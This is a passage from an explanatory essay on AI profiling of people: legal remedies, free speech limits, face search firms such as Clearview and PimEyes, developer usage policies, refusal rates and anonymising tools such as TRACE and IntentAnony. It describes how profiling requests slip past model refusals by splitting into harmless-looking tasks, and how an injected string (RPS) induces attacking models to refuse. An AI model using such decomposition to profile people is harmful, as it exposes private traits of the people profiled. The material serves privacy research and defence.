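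A request reveals an inference only if the company has stored it. A newer model could use a shopper's receipts to choose coupons without labelling anyone pregnant. The shop would then have no score to disclose and could deny having inferred a pregnancy.

A regulator could still test what the system does, for example by opening 200 loyalty accounts, buying the telltale products with 100 of them, and buying ordinary groceries with the rest. If 60 accounts in the first group receive baby coupons and only 5 in the second do, the purchases almost certainly affected the coupons. But the result would not show that the shop was looking for pregnant women, because software that only learns which products people buy together could behave the same way. Washington's definition might not cover such software, because the definition depends on the business using data to link a person with a health condition.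 A rule about the effect on shoppers would be easier to enforce here, but it could prohibit ordinary product recommendations.

### What remedy would she have?

A European shop would generally need the shopper's explicit consent to calculate the score, and would have to stop using it for direct marketing if she objected. Regulators can fine companies up to 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules. The GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions would probably not help her, because a coupon rarely affects someone as seriously as being refused a loan.

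To win compensation, she would also have to show that she suffered damage. The Court of Justice established this in 2023 in a case about Austria's postal service, which had used social and demographic data to estimate people's political leanings. One man was upset to learn that it had linked him to a particular party. The court held that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle someone to compensation, but that emotional harm does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness to qualify.

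In Washington, she could sue under the state's consumer protection law, but would have to prove an injury to her business or property, which an embarrassing coupon may not cause. California generally leaves enforcement of its privacy law to public officials, except after data breaches. In 2025 the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million after California's attorney general accused it of violations that included giving advertisers article titles suggesting that readers had particular illnesses.

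US federal courts require a concrete injury, which *Your Digital Doppelgänger* (2026) identifies as a particular obstacle for people harmed by inferences. An inference may affect how a company treats someone without a clear moment of injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had checked people's names against a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other criminals, and marked 8,185 people in the case as possible matches. The Supreme Court let 1,853 of them seek damages because the bureau had sent their files to other businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because nobody had shown that their false alerts left the bureau.

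Once a shopper's family has opened the coupons, none of these remedies can keep her pregnancy private, but they may still deter other shops from doing the same to their customers.

### Free speech

US companies can also argue that a use rule violates their right to free speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted selling or using pharmacy records to market drugs to doctors but let researchers and others use the same records. The court found, by six votes to three, that the state had singled out one kind of speech, marketing, and one group of speakers, drug makers.

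A law that let researchers predict pregnancy but barred shops from using those predictions in advertising might face the same objection. The *Sorrell* majority suggested that Vermont's case would have been stronger if it had allowed disclosure in only a few well-justified circumstances, as HIPAA does. A broad rule with narrow exceptions may therefore survive more easily than one aimed at a single unpopular use. Rules that require disclosure may also be safer, since New York's law on personalised prices has survived its free speech challenge.

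### National security

Many of these protections do not apply to the organisations with the most power to persecute people. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the GDPR does not cover governments' national security activities. Washington's law excludes government agencies, and California's covers only businesses. A European intelligence service could therefore use a face classifier that the AI Act bars the police from using, unless national or human rights law prevented it.

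The Privacy Act of 1974 comes closer to restricting political profiling by the US government. It bars federal agencies from keeping records of how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights, which include speech and protest. A list of people whom a model rates as likely to attend a demonstration would seem to be such a record. But the Act permits these records if they are relevant to authorised law enforcement, and an agency investigating a protest group as a terrorist threat could claim that exception. An agency could also try to avoid the rule by running the model again each time it wanted the names, rather than keeping a list.

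## Can AI developers restrict the capability?

An agency can rerun a model each time it wants a list of names, but only if someone supplies the model. Developers can therefore limit what an AI system will do or who may use it, even where no law requires them to. Such a limit is called a capability restriction. The longest record of developers restricting a capability is in face search, which uses a photograph of a stranger to find other pictures of that person online.

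### Face search at Google and Meta

*'Too dangerous'* (Allyn, 2023) reports that Google and Meta both built face search tools and kept them from the public. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said in 2011 that face search was the only technology Google had built and then withheld, because someone such as a dictator might misuse it.

The software converts each face into a faceprint, a list of numbers that is similar for two pictures of the same person. It compares the stranger's faceprint with an archive of faceprints, each stored with the web address of its picture. A developer therefore needs a good matching model and a very large collection of photographs, and Google and Meta had both.

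Two small companies built the product anyway. One was PimEyes, which two programmers in Poland founded in 2017. By 2023 it had about 12 staff and let anyone search for a face. It shows web pages rather than names, but users can often find a name through those pages. Under its rules, people may search only for themselves or for someone who has agreed, but nothing stops them from searching for anyone else. PimEyes' chief executive told Allyn that the site had intercepted only a few hundred cases of misuse. That figure is weak evidence of how common misuse is, because it leaves out every case the site failed to notice.

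Clearview AI, an American company, sold face search to police departments while trying to keep its existence secret, according to Live Science. It copied pictures from sites such as Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn without permission. BuzzFeed News once put its archive at more than 3 billion images, and Vlačihová's more recent *60 miliard tváří* puts it at 60 billion faces in its title.

About six years passed between Schmidt's remark and the founding of these companies, but restraint by large firms explains only part of the delay. Face recognition was much less accurate in 2011, so a start-up would have struggled to build a good tool. Restraint probably had a bigger effect on who uses face search than on when these companies appeared. Someone who wants to identify a stranger on a train has to know that PimEyes exists, whereas a button in Google's or Facebook's app would have shown the option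 to billions of people.

Legal risk also encouraged restraint. Illinois law penalises companies that scan residents' faces without consent, and Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a claim under it. In 2021, Facebook shut down its system for recognising people in users' photographs and deleted more than a billion faceprints, according to Digital Trends.

Meta has since come close to changing its mind. MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the company wanted its glasses to identify people for the wearer, partly to set them apart from rival products. In June 2026, *WIRED* found inactive code for the feature in an app on more than 50 million phones. Meta removed the code a day later and said it had made no final decision, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition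 code* (2026). *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the code had been there since January and that Meta denied removing it because of *WIRED*'s article. A company that voluntarily holds back a product can reverse that decision under competitive pressure.

### What regulators did about Clearview

In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union and agreed not to sell access to its faceprints to most private companies in the US. In 2025 a judge approved a second settlement, in a class action on behalf of people whose faces Clearview had copied. Clearview could not afford a large cash payment, so the settlement gave them a 23 percent stake in the company, which meant they would gain if it grew.

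European regulators have fined Clearview repeatedly, with the Netherlands imposing a 30.5 million euro fine in 2024. Vlačihová describes the case as a test of whether Europe can enforce the GDPR, and says it is going badly so far. The UK regulator fined Clearview about 7.5 million pounds in 2022 and ordered it to delete UK residents' data. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that the company was still contesting the fine in October 2026. Clearview argues that its technology does not monitor people's behaviour, which matters because UK data protection law applies to foreign companies with no British business mainly when they do such monitoring.

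Clearview also argues that a deletion order could end its business. It may be exaggerating to help its case, but the claim is plausible because an archive of billions of faces is harder to replace than a matching model, which other companies can build. The EU's ban on indiscriminate face scraping also targets such archives.

The US government still does business with Clearview AI despite all this. In September 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a $9.2 million contract for the company's facial recognition tool, to investigate child sexual exploitation and assaults on officers (Biometric Update's *ICE awards Clearview AI $9.2M facial recognition contract*). Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations* describes a February 2026 plan to put the tool in border intelligence units for "tactical targeting", a much vaguer purpose.

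Immigration agents could identify many people without Clearview. Their own app, Mobile Fortify, searches government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, and agents have used it on American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants, according to Bloomberg Government's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). The restrictions on Clearview have therefore been more effective against private buyers, such as a shop that wants to recognise its customers, than against the state.

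Gulf News' *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* describes InquiryIQ, a prototype that Clearview is testing. It takes the result of a face search and looks online for the person's aliases, employers, addresses and associates. Clearview says it has not released the tool to police and that a human would have to verify the findings. InquiryIQ does much the same work as the web-searching agents that profiled volunteers for under 3 dollars each. Those agents ran on commercial language models, whose developers set rules for their use.

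### Usage policies and closed accounts

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from aggregating, monitoring or profiling people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation. They also prohibit building face databases without consent, inferring sensitive attributes, and predicting crime solely from profiling. Some of these rules resemble the AI Act's bans, but the rule on sensitive attributes is broader because it is not limited to biometric data. A company that used OpenAI's models to infer strangers' health problems from their Reddit comments would break this rule.

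Governments can negotiate changes to developers' restrictions. Customers need OpenAI's approval for any national security, intelligence or law enforcement use. OpenAI may grant a partner exceptions to other rules, but it says that even approved customers must respect its prohibition on mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* similarly allows contracts that adapt the restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers. The Pentagon dispute showed how much pressure such a customer can apply. Developers also revise their own promises, as Google did in February 2025 when it dropped a 2018 pledge not to pursue surveillance technology that violates international norms.

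A policy deters only customers who expect the AI developer to notice a violation. OpenAI required customers to register their applications until November 2022, when it switched to automated and manual checks for violations. This lets customers start work immediately, but those who violate the policy can continue until OpenAI catches them.

In 2025, OpenAI disclosed that it had closed accounts linked to suspected Chinese surveillance projects. Its investigators believed that the tool for monitoring social media ran on a version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. If so, the users lost OpenAI's help with programming and promotional writing but kept the model that read the posts. OpenAI also obtained and published evidence of their plans, which it could not have done if they had used only software on their own machines.

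These reports cover only the accounts that OpenAI found and chose to describe, so they don't show what share of such work the company stops.

### Do models refuse?

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me!*, observe that requests to infer personal attributes look benign and, unlike requests for bomb-making instructions, do not trigger refusals. Refusals are hard to design because profiling consists of tasks that look harmless separately, such as summarising posts or comparing two documents. A model that declined all of these tasks would be of little use to historians, recruiters and people checking what strangers could learn about them.

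Models are more likely to refuse when a request plainly concerns a named person. GPT-4o refused 30 percent of such cases in Chen and colleagues' study, although the later GPT-4.1 refused none in a test with other volunteers. Even a 30 percent refusal rate would hardly hinder a profiler if another model accepted the rejected cases for a few dollars each. It might do more to deter someone acting on impulse, such as a jealous former partner who asks a chatbot once and gives up.

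### Models that nobody monitors

No provider can close an account or record a conversation when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer. Yan and colleagues' tests suggest how much accuracy a profiler would lose by using one. On a set of artificial comments, GPT-4o inferred the writer's attribute correctly 71 percent of the time and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 68 percent. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a good laptop, reached 57 percent.

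A well-equipped organisation would probably face a smaller gap than that, because it could run a much larger open model. Open-weight models were also among the best at identifying the speakers in the artificial interviews. A state agency or a data broker with a few engineers could therefore do without commercial providers, with a modest loss of accuracy. A stalker with no technical skill would find this harder, though companies can build easy-to-use services on open models too.

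OpenAI tries to slow the spread of similar models by forbidding customers to train substitutes on its models' outputs. The reason given in its policy is that such training can transfer a capability without the safeguards. The rule cannot affect models that people have already downloaded.

### Using inference to hide clues

The capability that exposes a writer can also show the writer what to change. Yan and colleagues' tool, TRACE, rewrites a post before its author publishes it:

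1. A small open model reads the post together with a question such as where the writer lives. TRACE measures how much weight the model gives each word just before it answers, and lists the words with the most.
2. A second model plays the attacker. It guesses the attribute and writes out its reasoning, which shows how separate clues combine.
3. A model rewrites the post, using the word list and the reasoning to decide which passages to change.
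4. TRACE repeats the process on the new version, so that it can catch clues the first rewrite left behind.

With GPT-4o as both rewriter and attacker, TRACE cut the attacker's accuracy from 71 to 27 percent on the artificial comments and from 71 to 34 percent on a second set of artificial profiles. Another model scored the rewritten text 87 out of 100 for keeping the meaning, staying readable and adding nothing false. An earlier tool by Staab and colleagues also pits an attacker against a rewriter but lacks the word list and written reasoning. With the same rewriter and attacker, it did slightly better than TRACE on the first set, cutting accuracy to 26 percent, but worse on the second, at 42 percent.

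The protection varies greatly by attribute. Against Llama 2 13B, TRACE reduced the share of correct guesses from 74 to 7 percent for location, but only from 79 to 53 percent for gender and from 51 to 41 percent for income. To hide a location, a rewriter can replace the name of a tram stop with something vaguer. Gender and income have only a few possible values in these tests, so an attacker with no clues will still often guess right.

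Yan and colleagues also tested a method called RPS, which leaves the post unchanged but adds a string of characters that prompts an attacking model to refuse. It cut the attacker's accuracy to below 7 percent on four open models, though accuracy rises to between 13 and 18 percent if the attacker guesses at random whenever the model refuses. Tuning RPS requires access to a model's internal probabilities, so they could not do this for GPT-4o or Gemini. A human reader can also still see the clues in the post.

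Removing clues can also defeat the purpose of a post. Someone who asks strangers about living with diabetes has to mention diabetes. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, therefore built IntentAnony, which infers the writer's purpose, keeps the details needed for it, and removes or blurs the rest. They compared it with four existing tools on two sets of Reddit-style text. The table gives the attacker's accuracy and a score for preserved meaning, both out of 100.

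| Tool | Accuracy, first set | Meaning, first set | Accuracy, second set | Meaning, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 100 | 61 | 100 |
| DIPPER (paraphrases) | 61 | 94 | 58 | 85 |
| Azure (masks names, places and similar) | 41 | 79 | 50 | 73 |
| RUPTA (balances privacy and usefulness) | 42 | 83 | 47 | 92 |
| Staab and colleagues' anonymiser | 37 | 83 | 33 | 85 |
| IntentAnony | 35 | 96 | 41 | 98 |

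Paraphrasing barely helped, which fits the earlier finding that people who reworded a comment often left the clue in. IntentAnony kept the most meaning, but on the second set the attacker was still right 41 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for Staab and colleagues' tool. On the first set, IntentAnony did not make income any harder to infer.

These tools protect better against a search through thousands of accounts than against a determined investigator, who may have other sources or keep reading. They also don't protect old posts that others have already copied. A writer who uses a commercial model has to send it the original text, including the identifying clues, but one who uses an open-weight model can keep the text on their own computer.

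The second step of TRACE is an attribute inference attack on a text whose author wants the result. If a developer trained its models to refuse every such request, they could no longer be used for this defence, and attackers could still use an open model.

### Limits on reading in bulk

Platforms can limit access to users' data even if AI developers don't restrict their models. Lermen and colleagues, whose system matched Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles, recommend that platforms limit how fast anyone can collect users' posts, detect automated copying and restrict bulk exports.

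A strict limit on reading posts can add years to a mass search. In July 2023 Twitter briefly restricted unverified accounts to reading 600 posts a day. If a platform kept that rule and its users had each written 857 posts, the average in Du and colleagues' Reddit sample, 1,000 such accounts would need almost four years to collect the posts of a million people. A profiler running many copies of a model at once could analyze the posts much faster than that, so data access would again be the binding constraint. But ordinary readers would dislike the limit too, and a profiler who controlled 100,000 accounts could collect the same posts in about two weeks.

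Charging for access is a weaker obstacle unless the price is very high. In 2023 Reddit set a price of 24 cents per 1,000 requests for heavy users of its data interface. One request can return up to 100 posts, so an average user's 857 posts would cost about a fifth of a cent, and a million users' posts about 2,000 dollars. Analysing those posts, at 59 cents per profile, would cost almost 300 times as much. Reddit's power to refuse customers is probably a greater obstacle than its price.

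Neither measure does much to protect a single target. Chen and colleagues' best agent used about 13 web addresses per person, fewer than many people open in an evening. A police force with a court order can demand an account's history from the platform, and anyone with an older copy of the posts can ignore the limits.

Platforms may also be making profiling easier. Chen and colleagues reviewed ten large social media platforms and apps with built-in AI features, such as search assistants, and found that half explicitly use people's posts as material for those features. In some cases, the AI tools still showed details such as phone numbers after the original posts were gone. When the researchers reported the problems, some platforms did not reply and only one indicated that it planned to fix them. Limits on data collection by outsiders do not apply to an assistant that a platform runs on its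 own archive.
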